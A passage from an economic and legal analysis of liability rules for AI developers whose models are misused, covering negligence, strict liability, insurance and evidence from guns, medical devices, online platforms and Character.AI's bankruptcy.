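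A safe harbour requires the same knowledge, but earlier. If the standard is set at basic safeguards, the developer stops there, because spending another $10 million would protect other people but not itself. The total cost to society is then $60 million, $5 million more than the best result and $30 million less than under full strict liability. If refusals really were this costly, even a weak safe harbour would be better than full strict liability. A safe harbour set at strong safeguards would do as well as negligence.

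Whoever writes the standard may get it wrong. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell finds that regulation does not reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator knows too little. Competition among Ball's private certifiers might produce better information. But in the example, a developer would save $12 million a year by switching from a certifier that requires strong safeguards to one that accepts basic ones. Certifiers could therefore attract business by lowering their requirements, and concern for their reputations might not stop them.

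If juries sometimes blame careful developers by mistake, a developer has a reason to do more than the law requires. In the example, it would move from strong to lockdown only if juries wrongly blamed it more than 56% of the time, which seems unlikely. But real developers can make much smaller adjustments, and a slightly stricter filter might seem worthwhile at a far lower error rate. If a court mistakenly set due care at lockdown, the developer in the example would comply, because lockdown would cost it 32 and strong 43.

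Negligence can be weakened here too, because victims must show that better conduct would probably have prevented their harm. Strong safeguards would prevent exactly half of the harm that remains under basic ones. If nobody can tell which victims would have been spared, none of them can show that their own harm would probably have been prevented. The developer then owes nothing and stays at basic safeguards, as it would under the weak safe harbour.

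Courts could avoid this by making the developer pay each victim in proportion to the chance that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. Shavell discusses proportional payments for a related problem, in which a harm may have come from any of several sources. In the example, a developer that kept basic safeguards would expect to pay $25 million in damages. This would raise its total cost from $6 million to $31 million, so it would choose strong safeguards.

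Legal costs also affect the ranking. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that each dollar of compensation comes with a dollar of legal costs. At that rate, legal costs would add $10 million to society's total under full strict liability, bringing it to $100 million, the same as under immunity. The total under liability for half the harm would rise from $55 million to $67.5 million, which would rank it below the weak safe harbour. Negligence should produce fewer successful suits, but each one costs more to fight because the two sides must argue about what the developer should have done.

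### Customers, strangers and reputation

Companies also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on the courts. If customers can see how dangerous each company's product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and Shavell shows that firms then take the right amount of care even without liability. This does little for the victims of misuse, because most of them, like the people in the shopping centre in Case A, aren't customers who could stop buying the product.

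Even with immunity, a developer could lose business if customers were disgusted to learn that its chatbot had helped a killer. In the model, that loss has the same effect as damages. A developer with immunity would adopt basic safeguards if it expected to lose business worth more than 12% of the harm, and strong ones if the expected loss exceeded 48%.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer would bear only part of that damage and so has too little reason to prevent it. Trout also thinks the race for market share distorts how developers spend their research money.

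### How much developers release

In the table, the developer always releases its model. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares how the two rules affect both how much people engage in a risky activity and how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he has no reason to drive less. A developer with strong safeguards likewise pays nothing for the remaining $25 million of harm.

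Suppose the model would bring society $40 million in benefits, half of which the developer would earn. Releasing it would cost society $55 million even with the best safeguards, so the developer should not release it. Under negligence, release would cost the developer only $18 million and earn it $20 million, so it would release the model. Under full strict liability, release would cost the developer at least $42 million, so it would not release the model.

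Strict liability can also stop a useful release. If the model were worth $200 million to the world and the developer earned $30 million from it, strict liability would keep it off the market and negligence would not. In Shavell's version of the economic model, prices solve this problem, because the firm adds its expected damages to the price and everyone who values the product above that price still buys it. A developer that charges for each use could do much the same, but the publisher of a free open-weight model can't, because it charges nothing.

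For that publisher, the only decision that matters may be whether to release the model, because spending more on refusals that criminals can remove barely reduces the harm. A negligence rule will then do little good unless the court asks whether a careful company would have released the model at all.

### What deployers and victims do

The rule for developers also affects how hard others try to prevent misuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no legal liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. This is another argument against the AI LEAD Act's rule on releasing deployers from a case.

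Splitting the bill under strict liability leaves both the developer and the deployer with too little reason to take precautions. If each pays half, each compares a full dollar of precautions with 50 cents of harm. Under negligence, as Shavell explains, a company that was careless when the other was careful pays for all the harm, so both have reason to take due care. Liability also affects how careful victims are. If the hospital in Case C could recover every loss from the publisher, it would have less reason to keep backups, unless the court reduced or refused its award because it had been careless.

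In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, Zennyo (2023) finds that when an online marketplace takes on liability, its sellers invest less in safety. But liability also encourages the marketplace to screen out sellers who could not pay for the harm they cause. By analogy, making developers liable might lead a reputable deployer to relax its checks, but also make it harder for a shell company with no assets to get access to a powerful model.

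In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing deployers. Only the deployers pay when something goes wrong, but the developer still spends money on safety because deployers will pay more for a safer model. It may spend too little, since it collects only part of the benefit. Making the developer liable instead changes the results little, presumably because the two sides bargain over the access fee and can pass the cost along. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one may cut profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

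This reasoning is more reassuring when a chatbot embarrasses a travel agency than when someone misuses a model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that accidents already cost deployers money. The savers in Case B take no part in the bargaining, so if neither company has to pay them, their losses will not affect the fee.

### Research into better safeguards

So far the developer has had to choose among existing safeguards. Suppose $8 million of research would improve the strong filter, cutting the remaining harm from $25 million to $10 million with no extra refusals. Society's total cost would fall from $55 million to $48 million, including the research.

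Under negligence, the developer would not do the research. It already meets the standard and pays for none of the remaining harm, so the research would only add to its costs. Under full strict liability, strong safeguards plus the research would cost it $36 million, compared with $42 million for lockdown, so it would do the research and refuse fewer honest users. Full strict liability was among the worst rules before, but in this version of the example it gives the best result.

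Under negligence, a developer's incentive to do safety research depends on what the research achieves. The developer gains from making a required filter cheaper to run, because it pays the running costs itself. But if it invents a more effective filter, juries may expect it to use that filter from then on. Competitors can also copy what it learns. Trout lists this copying, along with the large upfront costs of research, among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research. Strict liability would not remove either reason, but a public subsidy might.

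### Insurance

If developers cannot pay for the harm they may cause, lawmakers could require them to insure against it. Few would buy enough cover by choice. Shavell points out that if someone with only $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to bear.

According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Suppose the developer that could pay only a tenth of the harm must insure in full under strict liability. If the insurer can inspect its safeguards, the premium matches the expected harm at each level, and the developer's costs are again 100, 56, 43 and 42. The developer then adopts safeguards, but it goes as far as lockdown. If the insurer cannot inspect them, the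 premium is the same whatever the developer does, so the developer chooses no safeguards, as it would under immunity.

Compulsory insurance fits better with negligence. An insurer that saw strong safeguards would expect to pay no claims, so it could charge almost nothing. For basic safeguards, it would charge about $50 million. The developer's costs would be 100, 56, 18 and 32, so it would choose strong safeguards even though it could never have paid a large award itself. Letting only rich companies release models would be simpler, but Shavell notes that asset requirements can keep useful firms out.

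Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could become effective private regulators of the biggest developers. They can inspect a company, make cover conditional on certain safeguards and pay for safety research. But insurance makes customers less careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Trout expects this only if governments intervene. He favours requiring developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks from a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly, and would not let a company use an insurer that it alone owns.

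Such an insurer would still have to price disasters that have never happened. It would have the most influence over developers that run their models on their own servers, because it could inspect their monitoring every year and raise the premium if the monitoring got worse. It would have to judge the risk of an open-weight model before release, when it could still refuse cover.

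## What the evidence says about liability, immunity and care

Nobody appears to have measured how the threat of lawsuits changes what AI developers spend on safeguards against misuse. The nearest evidence comes from other industries, including medical devices, web hosting and guns. Much of it concerns products that injured their own users, so it is only a rough guide to harm that criminals cause.

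### Liability and research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what American manufacturers spent on research with what product liability cost them. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

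This partly supports the case for manufacturer liability. Liability apparently didn't stifle research at the typical company in the sample, although critics often claim that it does. But complex products such as helicopters both attract more lawsuits and need more research, so a comparison between companies cannot fully establish whether liability caused the extra research. The study also counted research of every kind, not just research on safety, and an AI developer that spent 15% more on making its model more capable would not make anyone safer by doing so.

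Very high liability can reduce innovation, as the lawsuits over Vitek's jaw implants showed. DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant, won only after years of litigation. Well before then, it and other large suppliers had decided that permanent implants were not worth the risk and stopped selling materials for them. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this episode as a natural experiment, comparing the change in patents for implants with the change for other medical devices, whose makers did not face the same problem. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents on the polymers themselves did not change significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

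This is probably the best evidence for a shield. DuPont was in much the same position as a developer whose model runs inside thousands of services. If a start-up that pays $500 a month for a model could expose the developer to a $50 million claim, the developer may stop serving start-ups in that field. Congress responded to the implant problem with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields suppliers of materials but not the companies that make the implants.

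The comparison is weaker for misuse. DuPont could not make Teflon that was unusable in badly designed jaw implants, whereas a developer can filter what its model does in other companies' services. Developers also earn much of their revenue from businesses that build on their models, so they can't cut off all these customers the way DuPont cut off implant makers. And counting patents treats every invention that was never made as a loss, even an implant that would have hurt people.

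In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) used records of leading medical device companies to study the effects of lawsuits. Companies that were sued became less likely to introduce new products, and so did other companies selling the same category of device. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The companies seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they sold. Whether that is good depends on how safe the missing products would have been, which the study did not measure. Supporters of liability may want this kind of delay for a dangerous open-weight model.

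Liability can also encourage innovation by making customers want safer equipment. Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that state limits on malpractice liability were associated with fewer medical device patents. This finding runs against a common fear, described in a Cato Institute research brief, that large malpractice awards have a "chilling effect" on new medical technology. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits apparently had less reason to buy devices that reduced their risk. By the same logic, making deployers liable could create demand for models with better safeguards, even if nobody could sue the developer.

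### Whether liability prevents accidents

Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* sets out the basic theory of deterrence, which researchers have struggled to confirm. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no good statistical evidence that product liability had reduced accidents. Their finding is not strong evidence that liability fails to deter, because accident rates also depend on roads, pilots and regulators, which could easily hide a modest effect.

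A 1994 law on small aircraft offers a cleaner test. It protects manufacturers from most suits over planes that are more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once planes reached that age and the manufacturer was immune. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care because they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer.

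Defenders of a shield can fairly cite this result, but it applies poorly to misuse. A pilot can prevent a crash and has every reason to, whereas taking away victims' right to sue a developer will not make the gunman in Case A more careful. The result might apply to the hospital in Case C, which could improve its backups. Immunity also gave the manufacturers little opportunity to skimp on safety, because they had designed those planes at least 18 years earlier, while an AI developer changes its models and filters all the time.

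### Removal on request

The best-known evidence of collateral censorship comes from copyright. A 1998 American statute protects an online service from liability for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, the service promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed services and copyright owners. They then drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of which automated systems had sent to Google.

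About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole archive. Another 28% raised other doubts, such as whether the use might have been lawful or whether the service could find the material. Some services told the researchers that they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they could lose their protection if they refused. Users had a right to object to removals but rarely used it.

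These figures describe flawed requests, some of which Google rejected, though they are often presented as the share of lawful material that services wrongly remove. The study did not weigh the mistakes against the piracy that the system prevented. It still supports the *Zeran* court's worry about notice rules, and that worry would apply to AI developers too.

Over-refusal by a chatbot differs in that nobody has to complain before a model refuses a question, so the company sets the error rate itself and can measure it. A paying customer will also notice a bad refusal sooner than a web searcher will notice a missing link.

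Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*, had people play the parts of services and users in a laboratory. The services removed too much content and the users objected too little. Both problems lessened when users could take a dispute to an independent body and the service had to pay the fee if it lost. Lawmakers could try a similar procedure for people whose AI accounts a developer has closed by mistake, though it would be impractical for each request a model refuses.

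### After the sex-trafficking exception

In March 2018, when Congress passed the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, Craigslist closed its American personals section rather than risk liability for some of the advertisements. Most of the advertisements had nothing to do with trafficking, but Craigslist withdrew them all because it could not cheaply separate the lawful ones from the criminal ones.

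There is little evidence that the exception helped victims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once and that courts had not awarded damages under its new civil provision. Investigators found it harder to locate victims because advertisers had moved to more sites, many of them abroad, with operators less willing to answer American subpoenas.

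But the law was not the only cause. Days before the president signed it, federal agents used older statutes to seize Backpage.com, the largest site in the market. The effects of the seizure are hard to separate from those of the exception. Surveys in which sex workers reported lower incomes and more danger have the same problem, and they reached only people who chose to answer.

*Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, by Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, studies an earlier period. Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times, so the paper compares cities that had the section with cities that did not yet have it. It estimates that the section reduced killings of women by 10% to 17%. The effect is surprisingly large, since sex workers are a small share of murder victims, but the comparison is more informative than a count of events before and after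 2018.

For AI, the episode mostly supports the warning that liability can make a company drop an entire service. A developer might stop its model from discussing computer security at all, and hackers might then move to a foreign open-weight model that nobody monitors. The episode is weaker evidence about negligence, because Craigslist feared prosecution for a new federal crime and civil suits under a vaguely worded law, and it could not have protected itself just by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

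### Gun makers and gun dealers

Guns should offer the closest comparison, because most suits against gun makers were about crimes by other people, and Congress stopped most of them in 2005. But no published study appears to compare gun makers' designs or sales practices before and after the law. It took effect nationwide at once, so there are no states without it to use as a comparison, and many courts were already dismissing such suits. Since 2003, Congress has also restricted the release of federal records that trace guns used in crimes to the shops that sold them.

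Before the shield, the threat of lawsuits led one gun manufacturer to accept safety measures that its competitors did not. In March 2000, facing suits from many cities, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to fit locks on its guns, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and supply only dealers who followed stricter rules. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales collapsed, and the owners who bought it the next year did not carry out most of the agreement. An AI developer whose safeguards irritate users could lose customers in the same way if its competitors face no similar pressure.

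The evidence on gun dealers is better. In Chicago, undercover officers posed as customers who were obviously buying guns for other people, and the city then sued dealers who had sold to them. Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals*, found that the flow of new guns to criminals there fell abruptly, by 46% relative to comparison cities. They found that similar action was followed by a more gradual decline in Detroit and no significant change in Gary, Indiana.

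New York City later sued dealers in other states whose guns kept turning up at its crime scenes. Many settled and accepted a monitor who checked their sales. Webster and Vernick (2013) studied ten of these dealers and found that a gun the dealers sold after the change was 84% less likely to turn up in a New York crime.

These studies bear most directly on misuse, since the harm came from deliberate crimes and the defendants were only suppliers. They support some liability over complete immunity. But the cities had chosen unusually bad dealers, who had a lot of room to improve, and the stings, publicity and monitors may have mattered more than the threat of damages. A dealer also meets each customer face to face, so it is more like the deployer in Case B, which could check its customers, than the publisher in Case C.

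Since 2021, New York and several other states have passed laws that let people sue gun companies for failing to take reasonable precautions. These laws rely on an exception in the federal liability shield for companies that violate a statute. Because the states acted at different times, researchers may soon get a better test by comparing how quickly new guns reach criminals in each state before and after its law.

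### What AI companies changed, and when

AI companies have introduced many safeguards soon after tragedies. These are some of the clearest examples.

| Company | Earlier pressure | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024: Megan Garcia sues over her son's death | October 2024: helpline messages for users who mention suicide, and stricter settings for minors |
| Anthropic | No known lawsuit over help with weapons | May 2025: filters against weapons requests on its most capable model |
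| Meta | August 2025: Reuters reveals internal rules that allowed romantic chats with children, and Hawley opens an inquiry | August 2025: new training to keep chatbots off romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| OpenAI | August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue | September 2025: parental controls |
| Character.AI | September 2025: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins an inquiry, with several lawsuits pending | November 2025: an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 |
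| OpenAI | February 2026: the press reports that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and Canadian ministers demand answers | February 2026: broader criteria for reporting users to the police |

The table shows company changes that closely followed lawsuits, but the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused them. Character.AI posted its first changes in the same week that Garcia sued, and OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raines filed their complaint. A company can hardly design, build and test a new system of linked family accounts in five weeks, so OpenAI had probably started earlier and may only have hurried.

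The larger problem is that a tragedy usually brings lawsuits, news coverage, official inquiries and customer anger at about the same time. When Character.AI announced its limits on under-18s, it cited inquiries from regulators, and Fortune (2025) noted that the FTC was investigating it and six other companies while several families were suing. The company also had commercial reasons to change its product. 404 Media attributes the new filters, age checks, advertisements and replacement models partly to regulation and partly to the "unworkable economics" of many AI apps. One user told the site that the new model felt "lobotomized", but that could just as easily have come from a cheaper model as from a stricter one.

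People who know the case well disagree about it too. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes a lawyer, Bergman, who hoped other companies would follow but said that developers "still need to take responsibility for what they've done". Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a trade association, compared the age limit to the voluntary ratings that film and video-game companies adopted. Both could be right, since industries often regulate themselves to avoid something worse.

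Publicity alone can lead companies to make safer products. In late 2009, newspapers reported that CT scanners had given some hospital patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), found that patents for ways of limiting radiation then increased relative to patents for other medical devices, and that companies brought more radiation-limiting products to market. They attribute this to customers' new awareness of the risk. Meta's changes of August 2025 fit that explanation fairly well, since they came about two weeks after the Reuters story.

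Most of the table concerns harm to users. Only two rows are about misuse, and no lawsuit came first in either case. Anthropic added its weapons filters under its own published safety policy. OpenAI changed its rules for contacting the police weeks after the Tumbler Ridge massacre, when reporters and ministers were asking why it had stayed silent. This is some evidence against the claim that developers do nothing about misuse until someone sues them. But lawyers can foresee lawsuits, as OpenAI's certainly could after Tumbler Ridge, so fear of being sued may partly explain even safeguards added before any suit.

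A better study would begin before the next legal change. Researchers could send the same dangerous and innocent requests to many companies' models every month, including models from companies that nobody has sued, and see which ones change after a ruling. The *Bouck* decision of March 2026, which concerned tools that write advertisements, would have been a good occasion. A test could have shown whether such tools stopped inventing claims about investments while ordinary chatbots, which the ruling did not directly affect, did not change. Companies' internal budgets and emails would help even more, and lawsuits may eventually reveal some of them.

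### What insurers are doing

Insurers lose money if they misjudge these risks, so they have a reason to estimate them correctly, but so far many prefer to avoid estimating them. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

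The largest developers have some insurance, but not much relative to the risk. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover little of the liability from dozens of wrongful death suits, let alone an epidemic.

A few specialists do look at safeguards before they offer cover. Since May 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold policies for losses from chatbot errors through the start-up Armilla, which first assesses how well a model works. The policy pays if the model later performs worse than the assessment indicated. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for companies that pass.

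Most of these customers are deployers who worry about mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a refund that the company never offered. No insurer appears to have published lower prices for developers with better weapons filters or faster monitoring teams, so the idea that insurers will act as private regulators of misuse is still mainly a forecast. Insurance against hacking has existed for much longer, and Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, found that it had done little to improve customers' security.

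The exclusions support the argument that developers are judgment-proof for the largest harms. They also give a rich developer more reason to be careful, since it would have to pay the damages itself. For a poor developer, they only remove one source of compensation for its victims.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Google and the company behind Character.AI disclosed settlements with families in five cases on 7 January 2026, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the next day, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first chatbot harm case from a state. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai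 files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's reporting on the bankruptcy papers, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It had also stopped developing its own models and was adapting open-weight ones to save money.

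The sale shows how little a court could have collected. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that the winning bid for the platform was worth over $32 million, and that Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash. If the company kept losing money at its August rate until the planned closing on 31 December, it would use up more than $20 million, about half of the cash from both deals.

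Injured people are also among the last creditors to be paid in a bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on particular assets come first. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lists ten kinds of claim that come next, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself, recent wages up to a limit, and many taxes. The only injury or death claims on the list are those against someone who drove a vehicle or boat while drunk or drugged, and they come tenth. A family whose child died after using a chatbot, like the families in Case A, would share whatever remained with landlords and suppliers. If $15 million remained for claims of $300 million, a family with a $10 million award would receive $500,000.

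Liability insurance could help injured people because it often pays them separately from the company's other debts, which is one reason the new exclusions matter. Injured people can also sue a solvent co-defendant. Google was a party to the January settlements, whose terms are confidential, and Character.AI's bankruptcy does not protect Google from later suits. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the lawsuits against Character.AI would be treated.

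The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so the buyer would normally take the business without its old liabilities. But after General Motors went bankrupt, a federal appeals court held in *In re Motors Liquidation* (2016) that such a sale could not cut off the claims of drivers whom the old company had never told about a defective ignition switch. If a user talked with the chatbot before a sale and then attacked someone after it, the victim might rely on that decision.

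Character.AI's buyer may be no easier to sue than Character.AI itself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and that a judge made the company reveal the investment firm behind it, Octave Advisors. Investors in an LLC normally risk only what they put in. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that a standard contract for bidders left out nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for any buyer.

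This supports the view that damages alone cannot discipline a developer with few assets, and the case for compulsory insurance or direct regulation. But it is only one company, and its lawsuits concerned harm to its own users. Its behaviour also doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the theory, because it shut teenagers out of open-ended chats in 2025, when it was already losing money and had relatively little for a court to take. Regulators, its reputation and the hope of finding a buyer may all have mattered more than damages. Researchers could follow a large group of AI companies to see how often safeguards weaken as cash runs out.
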